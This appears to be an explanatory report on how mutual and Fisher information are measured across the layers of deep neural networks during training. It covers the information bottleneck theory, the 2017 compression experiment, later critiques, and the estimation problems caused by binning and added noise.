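# Tracking information flow through deep networks to understand how they learn

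## Networks, training and two measures of information

Information-flow analysis is a way of studying deep neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current machine learning. Researchers measure how much information about a target, such as the class of an image or the position of an object, remains at each layer, and track how that amount changes during training. They mostly use two measures. Mutual information, which comes from the communication theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, suits targets that are labels. Fisher information, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s, suits targets that vary continuously. By either measure, a network that passes its data through one layer after another can lose information about the target but cannot create any. For any given network, it remains open where the losses occur and whether training reduces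 them.

### Layers, weights and training

A feedforward network takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and transforms it L times in succession. In the notation of Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, the step at layer ℓ is

φ_ℓ(x) = σ(A_ℓ φ_{ℓ−1}(x) + b_ℓ), with φ_0(x) = x.

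The matrix A_ℓ holds the layer's weights and the vector b_ℓ its biases. The layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by A_ℓ and adds b_ℓ. It then applies a nonlinear activation function σ to each resulting number separately; without σ, the whole network would reduce to a single linear map. Two common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations.

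The weights and biases start at random values, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. The usual loss for class labels is cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. For continuous targets it is often the mean squared error. An optimiser, typically some form of stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

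A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss does not show that it will do well on new data. The aim is a low average loss on new data from the same source, and the gap between that average and the training loss is the generalisation error. Nobody can calculate the average loss exactly, because the true distribution of the data is unknown, so practitioners estimate it by measuring the loss on data they have set aside. In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, for instance, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) trained on 80% of their data and kept 20% for validation. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the network is overfitting.

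### The activations as a random variable

An ordinary network with constant weights is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same activations. Probability theory still applies to the activations because the input is random. If X is an image drawn at random from some source, then T_ℓ = φ_ℓ(X), the list of activations at layer ℓ, varies from draw to draw and has a probability distribution. That distribution depends on the weights, so it changes with each epoch of training. To follow information over training, a researcher pauses training at chosen epochs, feeds many inputs through the network, and examines the distribution of activations at every layer.

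Entropy measures how uncertain a random variable is. For a variable A with a finite number of possible values,

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a variable with eight equally likely values has three. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

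I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

Mutual information is symmetric in A and B. It is zero exactly when they are independent, and it does not change if a one-to-one function relabels the values of either variable. A network can therefore rotate, stretch or scramble its activations without changing their mutual information with another variable, as long as the operation can in principle be undone.

At each layer, the mutual information I(X;T_ℓ) measures how much information the layer retains about the input X, relevant or not, and I(T_ℓ;Y) measures how much it retains about the true label Y. Plotting the two against each other over training gives the information plane.

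A toy example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a source produces eight pictures with equal probability, four of cats and four of dogs, and the label is the species. Then H(X) is three bits and I(X;Y) is one bit. The first layer merges the pictures into four pairs, each from one species, which keeps two bits about the picture and the full bit about the label. The second layer then merges the pairs into two groups of two, so I(X;T_2) is one bit however the pairs are grouped. If one group contains the cats and the other the dogs, I(T_2;Y) is also one bit. If each group contains one pair of cats and one pair of dogs, I(T_2;Y) is zero.

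### Why information cannot rise with depth

In the second of those cases no later layer can repair the damage, and the reason is general. A sequence of variables is a Markov chain if each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. A plain feedforward network produces such a chain,

Y – X – T_1 – T_2 – … – T_L,

because each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's and from nothing else. The true label belongs at the far left. Labels did influence the weights during training, but with the weights now constant, the label of a picture can affect the activations only through the picture itself. The chain also presupposes that no link jumps over a layer, and skip connections, which do exactly that, get a section of their own later.

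The data processing inequality is a theorem about such chains, and *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) derives it in a few lines from the chain rule of mutual information. For two successive layers, the rule splits the information that they jointly hold about Y in two ways:

I(Y; T_ℓ, T_{ℓ+1}) = I(Y;T_ℓ) + I(Y;T_{ℓ+1}|T_ℓ)

I(Y; T_ℓ, T_{ℓ+1}) = I(Y;T_{ℓ+1}) + I(Y;T_ℓ|T_{ℓ+1}).

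The last term of the upper line is what the deeper layer adds about Y for someone who already has the shallower one. It is zero, because the deeper layer is computable from the shallower. Equating the two lines leaves

I(Y;T_ℓ) = I(Y;T_{ℓ+1}) + I(Y;T_ℓ|T_{ℓ+1}).

Mutual information is never negative, so the left side is at least as large as I(Y;T_{ℓ+1}). The same steps work with X in place of Y. Over the whole network,

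I(X;Y) ≥ I(T_1;Y) ≥ I(T_2;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(T_L;Y)

H(X) ≥ I(X;T_1) ≥ I(X;T_2) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_L).

*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (Alomrani, 2021) misprints both rows with every sign reversed, although its text correctly describes information as degenerating with depth. A network whose weights are all zero shows why the reversed signs are wrong. It produces the same output for every picture, so its last layer holds no information about anything. If the reversed signs were right, the input could hold no information either.

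The two possible meanings of Y, the true label and the network's own output, can also be confused. If Y is the output, information about it cannot fall with depth, because deeper layers are closer to the output. In a deterministic network with finitely many possible outputs, this information is the same at every layer, since the activations at any layer determine the output. Neither fact bears on how much information the network retains about the true label.

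The inequality compares layers at the same epoch and doesn't limit how a single layer changes between epochs. I(T_3;Y) can rise a great deal during training, as long as it does not exceed I(T_2;Y) at the same epoch and no layer exceeds I(X;Y). Depth can still help. The raw pixels fully specify a picture's class, but no simple rule can extract it from them. The layers can rearrange the information they retain into a form that the last layer can use.

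Two layers contain equal information about Y when the leftover term, I(Y;T_ℓ|T_{ℓ+1}), is zero. The deeper layer is then a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the information about Y in the shallower one. In general, a function T of the data X is sufficient for Y if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), or equivalently if the variables also form a chain in the order Y – T – X. The input is trivially sufficient for any target, so statisticians look for a minimal sufficient statistic, which can be computed from every other sufficient statistic and so contains only detail that they all share. In the toy example, the second layer that separates cats from dogs is minimal, while the first layer is sufficient but not minimal.

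### Fisher information

In many scientific uses, a neural network estimates a continuous quantity instead of choosing a label. For example, a physicist may want to find an object's horizontal position, θ, from a noisy photograph. Here θ is a property of the scene. Machine-learning papers often use θ for a network's weights, and a separate literature studies Fisher information about those weights, which is a different quantity from the Fisher information in this report.

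Let p(X;θ) be the probability density of the data when the parameter has the value θ. The derivative of log p(X;θ) with respect to θ, known as the score, measures how strongly a particular observation favours a slightly larger θ over a slightly smaller one. Its average is zero. Fisher information is its average square, and hence its variance:

F(θ) = E[(∂ log p(X;θ)/∂θ)²].

The symbol for this quantity varies too. Weimar and colleagues write I, and Rioul (2007), in *Information Theoretic Proofs of Entropy Power Inequalities*, writes J. Later sections use J for linear Fisher information, a lower bound on F that is easier to measure.

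When F is large, a small change in θ visibly alters the distribution of the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' densities, is the usual measure of how far apart they are. For small δ, the divergence between the distributions at θ and θ + δ is approximately ½F(θ)δ². F is therefore the curvature of the divergence at δ = 0, and it can vary with θ.

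The practical meaning of F comes from the Cramér–Rao bound. An estimator is any rule that turns the data into a guess θ̂, and it is unbiased if its guesses are right on average. For every unbiased estimator,

Var(θ̂) ≥ 1/F(θ).

The bound follows from the covariance between the guess and the score, which is exactly 1 if the average guess equals θ. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ Var(θ̂) × F(θ). This form of the bound applies only to unbiased estimators. For biased estimators, the 1 is replaced by the square of the rate at which the average guess changes with θ. A rule that always answers "zero" has an average guess that never changes, so the 1 becomes 0 and the bound allows the rule's zero variance.

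Fisher information obeys a data processing inequality of its own. In the chain θ – X – T_1 – … – T_L the parameter need not be random; the condition is only that θ influences each layer through the one before it. Then F at any layer is at most F at the layer before. One route to this result goes through the divergence: processing cannot push two distributions further apart, and *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) obtains the inequality for F by letting the two parameter values approach each other. Rioul's proof is more useful here because it also gives the size of the loss. The score of the processed data T is the average of the original score over all the inputs that would have produced the same T. It follows that

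F_X(θ) = F_T(θ) + E[Var(score of X | T)].

The second term measures how uncertain the score remains when only T is known. It is a variance, so it cannot be negative, which gives the inequality. It is zero exactly when T determines the score, which Rioul shows is equivalent to T being sufficient. (Weimar and colleagues mention a constructed counterexample to the equivalence of sufficiency and preserved Fisher information, but consider it irrelevant to their networks.) The abstract of Zegers (2015), *Fisher Information Properties*, correctly states that Fisher information decreases along a Markov chain, but the introduction wrongly states that it increases with distance from the parameter.

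Which measure to use depends mostly on the target. We can't differentiate with respect to a label such as "cat", so Fisher information about it is undefined. Mutual information is defined for labels and can never exceed H(Y). For a continuous parameter θ, Fisher information directly gives a limit on how precisely θ can be estimated, and unlike mutual information, it doesn't require assuming which values of θ are likely beforehand. Mutual information can also be infinite between a continuous input and a deterministic function of it, which Weimar and colleagues give as a reason for preferring Fisher information.

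### A worked example: 256 noisy pixels

Weimar and colleagues tested their method on artificial images of 16 × 16 = 256 pixels, in which every pixel is an independent Gaussian variable with mean θ and variance 1. The network has to recover θ. Everything about this case can be calculated by hand.

The score for one pixel x is x − θ, which has variance 1, so one pixel carries F = 1. Because the pixels are independent, the density of the whole image is the product of their densities. Its logarithm is a sum, so the pixels' scores add, and so do the variances of those scores. The image therefore carries F = 256, and no unbiased estimator of θ can have a variance below 1/256, or a standard error below 1/16.

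Averaging the pixels replaces 256 numbers with one. The average is Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1/256, so its Fisher information is still 256. As an estimator of θ it attains the bound, as *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows for normal samples. Rioul's identity explains why averaging loses no Fisher information. The score of the image is the sum of x − θ over all pixels, which can be calculated from the average, so no uncertainty about the score remains once the average is known.

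Keeping 64 of the pixels and discarding the rest leaves 64 numbers instead of one, yet loses far more information. The score of the 192 missing pixels is now unknown and has variance 192, so F falls to 64. The smallest possible standard error doubles to 1/8. How much information a layer retains evidently depends on which combinations of its inputs it computes, and only loosely on how many.

The activation function can also do damage. Suppose that a step keeps only the sign of a pixel. The result is a coin flip, with a probability of "plus" that depends on θ, and Stein, Mezghani and Nossek (2013), in *A Lower Bound for the Fisher Information Measure*, work out its Fisher information exactly. With the threshold at zero it is

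F(θ) = (2/π) · exp(−θ²) / (1 − erf²(θ/√2)),

where erf is the error function, which is zero at zero. At θ = 0 this leaves 2/π, or about 0.64 of the original. Engineers know the same factor from radio receivers that record a single bit per measurement: *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) derives it as the limit for very weak signals. Further from the threshold the loss is heavier. At θ = 1 the formula gives 0.44 and at θ = 2 only 0.13, because almost every pixel is then positive and one more plus sign is hardly news.

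The order of operations matters for the same reason. At θ = 0, F is about 163 whether we take the signs of all 256 pixels or average the pixels first and take the sign of the average. At θ = 1/8, F is still about 162 for the signs of the separate pixels, but it is only about 34 for the sign of the average, because the average now lies two of its own standard deviations above the threshold. Measuring F only at θ = 0 would have missed this difference.

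### Where a network can lose information

If a step is invertible, its output determines its input and therefore the score, so both F and mutual information are unchanged. Information can be lost only at steps that cannot be inverted. Weimar and colleagues explain that this happens in a plain network in two ways: the step reduces the dimension of the data, or the activation function maps different inputs to the same value.

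Tanh is strictly increasing, so in principle it loses no information. ReLU is not invertible, since it sends every negative number to zero. For a single pixel at θ = 0, Rioul's identity gives the loss in Fisher information as half the variance of a pixel known only to be negative, or 0.18. ReLU therefore retains about 0.82 of the Fisher information, while the sign alone retains 0.64. A wide enough layer can avoid this loss. If one unit receives the pixel with weight 1 and another receives it with weight −1, one of them passes on the pixel's size whichever sign it has, so their two outputs together determine the pixel.

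Fisher information can thus be lost only at a non-invertible step, but not every such step loses it. Averaging 256 pixels, for example, cannot be undone, yet it keeps all of F because what it discards has no bearing on θ. Outside the exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, there is usually no sufficient statistic much smaller than the data. Without one, a network that must reduce hundreds of pixels to one estimate will lose some Fisher information however well it trains. Weimar and colleagues therefore use "conservation" to mean that Fisher information stays approximately the same from layer to layer.

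## The information plane: tracking mutual information during training

A layer can lose most of its information about the input and still keep everything about the label, as happened when the toy network sorted eight pictures into cats and dogs. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek turned this kind of selective loss into an optimisation problem, the information bottleneck. They looked for the representation T of an input X that minimises

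I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term penalizes information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. The positive number β sets how many bits about the input are offset by one bit about the label.

For the eight pictures, keeping the exact picture scores 3 − β, keeping only the species scores 1 − β, and keeping nothing scores 0. Lower is better, so the species always beats the exact picture, and it beats keeping nothing as soon as β exceeds 1. In real data an input rarely settles its label with certainty, and the trade-off is then more gradual. The optimal T is generally random, and assigns an input x to the value t with probability

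p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x;β).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Inputs that predict similar labels tend to share a value of t, and a larger β preserves finer distinctions between them. As β varies, the optimal representations trace a curve on the information plane. The curve's slope at each point is 1/β, and no representation can lie above the curve.

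### Layers as bottlenecks

The link to deep learning came from Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, who proposed treating every layer of a network as a bottleneck. A good layer, on their account, keeps as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about the layer before it. They scored layer ℓ by

I(T_{ℓ−1};T_ℓ) + βI(Y;T_{ℓ−1}|T_ℓ),

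where the second term is the information about the label that the step from one layer to the next destroys. Deeper layers would correspond to smaller values of β. The paper had no measurements, and its picture of a network's path across the information plane was hypothetical.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression is "necessary for generalization", that is, for doing well on new data. They relied on a bound that Tishby had proved with Ohad Shamir and Sivan Sabato. Suppose T has K possible values, there are |Y| classes, and we estimate I(T;Y) from n examples. The estimate can then differ from the true value by at most about a constant times K|Y|/√n. Since K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), each extra bit about the input doubles the bound, and it takes four times as many examples to halve it again. But the bound doesn't show that compression is necessary, because it only limits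 how large the error can be, and a network with a large bound may still have a small error.

In 2015 they saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms would reach the optimum, and hoped for new ones that would come closer. Two years later Tishby and his doctoral student Ravid Shwartz-Ziv reported that ordinary stochastic gradient descent already came very close.

### The 2017 experiment

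Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, chose a task small enough to enumerate every input. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns and makes H(X) exactly 12 bits. The digits stood for 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, and the label depended only on features that don't change when the sphere is rotated. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and all the patterns in a group have the same label probabilities. A layer that recorded only the group would therefore keep at most 6 bits of information about the input and lose none about the label. The two labels were about equally common, and the input almost completely determined the label, so I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits.

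Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a fully connected network with up to seven tanh layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. (The text gives the widths as 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2, but a figure caption gives slightly different numbers.) They trained it by stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, without regularisation (techniques that push a network towards simpler solutions).

To measure the information in a layer at a given epoch, they took its activations for all 4,096 input patterns. They divided the range of tanh, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's activation with its bin number. A layer's state was then a list of bin numbers, so a two-unit layer had 30 × 30 = 900 possible states. They counted how often each state occurred with each pattern and each label, and from these counts calculated the layer's mutual information with the input, I(X;T), and with the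 label. Because a pattern always led to the same state at a given epoch, I(X;T) equaled the entropy of the states. It was 12 bits if every pattern had its own state, and one bit if the patterns were split equally between two states.

Each layer at each epoch became one point on the information plane. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated this for 50 networks with different starting weights and different training samples. In the main experiment, each sample contained 85% of the patterns. They calculated I(T;Y) over all the patterns, including those outside the training sample, so it reflects how useful a layer is on new data.

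The deeper layers began with little information about the label. During the fitting phase, I(T;Y) rose in every layer. The paths turned left at around epoch 350 of 10,000, when the compression phase began, and I(X;T) then fell slowly until the end of training. Fitting therefore took about 3.5% of the training, and compression took almost all the rest. The 50 networks followed similar paths and finished at nearby points, close to the optimal curve.

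Compression did not always help, even in this experiment. During the compression phase, I(T;Y) mostly kept rising in networks trained on 85% of the patterns, but it fell considerably in those trained on only 5%. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this overfitting largely to compression.

They also recorded the gradients, which the optimiser uses to change each weight and which vary from batch to batch. At first the average gradient was much larger than this variation, so the weights drifted steadily in one direction. Later the variation was much larger than the average, and the weights wandered almost at random, as particles do in diffusion. The change from drift to diffusion happened at about the same epoch as the left turn on the information plane. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022) varied the batch size and found that the two events shifted together. On MNIST,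 a standard collection of handwritten digits, the 2017 paper reported the same change in the gradients but no measurements of mutual information.

Extra layers seemed to make training much faster. In a comparison of networks with one to six hidden layers, the one-layer network still had a low I(T;Y) after 10,000 epochs, while the output of the six-layer network held all the relevant information within 400. However, the networks also differed in width. Each added layer was two units narrower than the one before, so the deeper networks passed their data through fewer units.

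### The explanation offered

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured a fall in a binned estimate of I(X;T) in small tanh networks. The fall began at about the time the gradients became noisy. To explain it, they argued that noise spreads the weights out during diffusion until their distribution is as random as a low training error allows. In their account, this maximises H(X|T), and since H(X) is constant, I(X;T) must fall. They believed that the resulting compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

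The benefit of depth followed from the same idea. In simple diffusion, entropy grows only with the logarithm of time, so the time needed to compress by ΔI grows like exp(ΔI/D), where D measures how fast the weights diffuse. Several small compressions are therefore much faster than one large compression with the same total. With D = 1, a single compression of 6 nats takes about e⁶ ≈ 403 time units, while three compressions of 2 nats each take about 3e² ≈ 22.

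The experiment could not establish any of these causes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not train a network without gradient noise to see whether the compression would disappear, or compare networks that differed only in how much they compressed. Alomrani notes that they also did not derive the compression of layers from the noise in the weights.

### Saxe and colleagues test the claims

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues ran the missing experiments in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), after presenting a first version at a conference in 2018. They first reran the original code and reproduced both phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they divided the range up to the largest activation that any unit reached during training into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) now rose in every ReLU layer and did not fall again, yet the network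 still generalised well. Larger networks trained on MNIST behaved the same way when the researchers used an estimator that adds a little Gaussian noise to the activations instead of binning them, although that comparison used only one training run for each network.

A model with one hidden unit shows why the activation function matters so much. The unit receives a Gaussian input multiplied by a weight w. With tanh, a small w keeps the unit on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, where increasing w spreads the activations over more bins. When w is very large, almost every activation is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two outermost bins, so knowing the bin gives little more than the sign of the input, which is one bit. The binned information therefore first rises and later falls as w grows. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero and the other half spread over more and more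 bins, so the information only rises. Weights tend to grow during training, and in a tanh network they have to, because with small weights it can compute only roughly linear functions.

Since tanh loses no information, the loss comes from the bins. Saxe and colleagues confirmed this by moving the bin edges so that the bins were narrower towards −1 and 1, where tanh squeezes large inputs together. The compression then disappeared from most layers of the same network. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, I(X;T) stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training.

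Saxe and colleagues avoided estimation altogether by using deep linear networks, which have no activation function. A "teacher" network generated the data by multiplying Gaussian inputs by random weights and adding noise, and a "student" network learned to imitate it. Every layer of the student then has Gaussian activations, so I(X;T) has an exact formula once one assumes a particular amount of noise in the measurement. I(X;T) rose during training both in a student that generalised well and in one that overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the original patterns compressed but still overfitted. In these networks, compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. However, every direction in the linear task's input had the same variance and was equally likely to matter, and Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that real data might differ.

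Saxe and colleagues tested the role of noise by calculating each gradient from the entire training set, which removes the variation between batches. Tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and ReLU networks still did not compress. The change from drift to diffusion also occurred in ReLU and linear networks that never compressed. So gradient noise was not needed for the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen, and the change in the gradients did not reliably produce compression.

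Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theory. The randomness of the weights is how much they would vary between training runs, while H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input given the activations of one trained network. The weights can therefore vary widely between runs without increasing H(X|T) within a single run.

Networks can nevertheless learn to ignore irrelevant input. In another linear experiment, 30 inputs affected the target and 70 carried only noise. The hidden layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones kept growing. This selective compression happened at the same time as fitting. It would not have been visible from I(X;T) alone, because the layer's total information about the input did not fall.

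### The dispute over ReLU measurements

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public reviewing site OpenReview while the conference paper was still under review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, report that the reply was titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". In the reply, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators, one based on added noise and the other on distances between neighbouring activations, and still found no compression in ReLU networks. They also argued that a more accurate estimator could not resolve the disagreement, because the width of the bins or the amount of noise is an assumption about what to measure.

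The criticism of their ReLU measurements had some merit. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the use of one set of bins for a whole ReLU network and found that the largest activation could differ by a factor of up to 100 between layers and epochs. Bins wide enough for the largest values can put all of another layer's activations into the lowest bin, so the estimate misses any changes among them.

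To fix this, they chose new bin edges for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. They also adapted the estimator that adds Gaussian noise by scaling the noise to the largest activation in the layer. The two methods gave similar results. On the 2017 task, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, depending only on their random starting weights. One compressed first and fitted afterwards, one only fitted, and in another the hidden layers hardly moved on the information plane. These movements mostly cancelled out when averaged over 50 starts, so an average plot could show no compression even though individual networks did compress. Networks with several other activation functions that do not level off at both ends, including ELU and Swish, showed compression even on average.

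L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, made a larger difference. When Chelombiev and colleagues added it, the ReLU networks compressed clearly, even with the smallest penalty tested, and stopped overfitting. The penalty could have caused both effects, so this does not establish that compression prevented the overfitting. Across networks without the penalty, those whose hidden layers compressed more were not significantly more accurate, though compression in the output layer did correlate with accuracy.

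Adaptive bins also have a drawback, because the measure changes along with the network. If a layer had a single unit and all its activations were distinct, bins with equal counts would give the same entropy at every epoch, however tightly the activations clustered. A fall in the estimate must therefore come from repeated values, such as the zeros that ReLU produces, or from changes in how the units vary relative to one another. Chelombiev and colleagues conceded that they had not rigorously derived their methods.

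Other papers also reported compression in ReLU networks, but not all of them answered Saxe and colleagues directly. Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, built a faster estimator that groups similar activations by hashing. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, they observed both phases in the disputed ReLU case. Herwana and Kadian (2022), in *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference*, also reported two phases with ReLU on images of digits. But they trained their network on the bottleneck objective, which directly rewards compression, so their result is little evidence about ordinary training.

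Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by making the bins part of the network. They rounded every activation to one of 256 levels during both training and measurement, so later layers received only the rounded values and I(X;T) could be calculated exactly. On the 2017 task, the last hidden layer of the tanh network compressed, while the earlier ones barely changed. None of the ReLU network's hidden layers showed a compression phase, but the output layer compressed in both networks. The original finding was therefore not purely an artefact of binning activations only for measurement, and Saxe and colleagues were right that it did not extend to every network. On MNIST, a ReLU network that narrowed to two units showed slight compression and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and only their output layers lost any measurable information about the input.

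*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed these studies in a table of 20 entries. Six reported compression, five reported none, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the five that reported none, a study of infinitely wide networks. The dispute was largely about measurement. Geiger argued that results from different estimators are not directly comparable, and that the compression in many information plane plots may be geometric, meaning that activations cluster or shrink relative to the bins without any loss of information about the input.

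## Why mutual information is hard to measure inside a network

In a deterministic network with an activation function such as tanh, the true value of I(X;T_ℓ) is either infinite or a constant that training almost never changes. The shape of a curve that rises and falls on the information plane must therefore come from something else, such as bin width. Researchers have responded by reinterpreting the old plots and by changing the networks so that I(X;T_ℓ) is finite and depends on the weights.

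### Infinite for continuous inputs, log N for a dataset

Suppose X is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a unit outputs T = tanh(X). Because tanh is invertible, T determines X exactly. Each binary digit of X contributes one bit, and X has infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is infinite. It remains infinite if X is multiplied by any nonzero weight before tanh is applied.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T_ℓ), the mutual information between the input and layer ℓ, is infinite at every layer of a network for almost every choice of weights. Their theorem assumes that at least part of the input's distribution is continuous. It covers activation functions that are smooth and always increasing, such as tanh and the sigmoid, as well as leaky ReLU, which multiplies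 negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The result holds however narrow the layer is, because a single real number has infinitely many digits.

Ordinary ReLU is a partial exception. If the inputs fall into two separate intervals, for example, some ReLU networks map each interval to a single value, so the information about the input is at most one bit. But wherever a ReLU unit passes on a continuous range of values, that information is infinite. Information about a label is always finite, because I(T_ℓ;Y) cannot exceed H(Y).

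Experimenters often treat the N distinct inputs in their dataset as the whole distribution, each with probability 1/N, so H(X) is log N. If the network gives every input different activations, I(X;T_ℓ) is also log N and I(T_ℓ;Y) equals I(X;Y), whatever the weights. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that strictly increasing activation functions give this result for almost all weights. For the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 experiment, log N is 12 bits.

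I(X;T_ℓ) can change only when two inputs with different activations start to share the same ones, or when two inputs that shared activations stop doing so. As the weights vary, it therefore stays constant except for sudden jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it, as Amjad and Geiger note.

### What the bins measure

Binning can make the measured information change during training even when the true information is constant. Suppose a tanh unit receives eight equally likely inputs, four from each of two classes. Early in training, its activations are −0.28, −0.20, −0.12 and −0.04 for the first class and the corresponding positive values for the second. Late in training, they are −0.99, −0.98, −0.97 and −0.96 for the first class and again the corresponding positive values for the second. We divide the range from −1 to 1 into equal bins and calculate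 the information about the input from the bin each activation falls into.

| Number of bins | Bin width | Early estimate of I(X;T) | Late estimate of I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 40 | 0.05 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| 400 | 0.005 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The same activations appear to gain information, compress, or stay unchanged, depending only on the bin width. The true I(X;T) is three bits throughout, because the eight activations are always distinct. With three bins, the estimate of I(T;Y) also rises from zero to one bit. This looks like a fitting phase, but the unit's activations carried the full bit about the label from the start.

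Like Saxe and colleagues, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the apparent compression in the 2017 network disappeared with much finer bins. The binned information is the entropy of the bin numbers, so it is high when activations spread over many bins and low when they fall into a few. The earlier plots therefore showed how tightly the activations clustered, which is a form of geometric compression.

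Gaussian noise added only for the measurement works much like binning. Geiger shows that the estimate then depends on the distances between activations relative to the standard deviation of the noise. Halving every activation has the same effect as doubling that standard deviation or the bin width, so a layer can appear to compress merely because its activations shrink.

Binning can also miss clustering. With m bins per unit, a layer of d units has m^d possible states, so in a wide layer almost every input gets its own state. Goldfeld and colleagues tested a convolutional network on 10,000 handwritten digits, using only two bins per unit. The binned entropy stayed at about ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, in every layer and at every epoch. Yet after a single epoch, the fully connected layers placed images of the same digit noticeably closer together than images of different digits.

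### Noise in every neuron

To get a quantity that can really change, Goldfeld and colleagues made noise part of the network. Each hidden layer computes

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_{ℓ−1}) + Z_ℓ,

where f_ℓ is the usual layer function and Z_ℓ is Gaussian noise, independent for each neuron, with standard deviation β. The noise is present during training, and the next layer receives the noisy values. Any detail that the noise obscures is therefore lost to the network as well as to the researcher.

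In communications engineering, this is a Gaussian noise channel, with the layer's noiseless output as the transmitted signal and T_ℓ as the received signal. When two inputs have noiseless outputs much closer together than β, the noise makes them nearly indistinguishable to the next layer. I(X;T_ℓ) is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable.

Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated this with one tanh neuron, a noise level of β = 0.01 and four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. At the start the weight is zero, so the four outputs coincide and the mutual information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs separate. The three from the same class then converge near −1, and the information dips around epochs 1,000 and 10,000 as they merge one after another. Four distinguishable outputs would carry 2 bits, while a merged group of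 three and a single output carry 0.81. With much larger noise, the three outputs never become distinguishable, and the information only rises as the two classes separate.

The estimator uses the fact that the distribution of the noise is known. It calculates

I(X;T_ℓ) = h(T_ℓ) − h(T_ℓ|X),

where h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. To estimate h(T_ℓ), the researchers run n inputs through the network and record the layer's output just before it adds its own noise. They centre a Gaussian of width β on each recorded point, and the resulting mixture approximates the distribution of T_ℓ. Its entropy has no simple formula, so they draw random points from the mixture and average the negative logarithm of its density. For h(T_ℓ|X) they run each input many times with fresh noise in the earlier layers, apply the same procedure, and average over the inputs.

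The largest term in the error bound is proportional to c^d/√n, where d is the number of neurons in the layer, n is the number of samples and c is a constant. In one of Goldfeld and colleagues' plots, the bound required four billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats. They used four million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. A better estimator would not remove the difficulty. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) proved that the number of samples needed for this kind of problem must grow exponentially with d.

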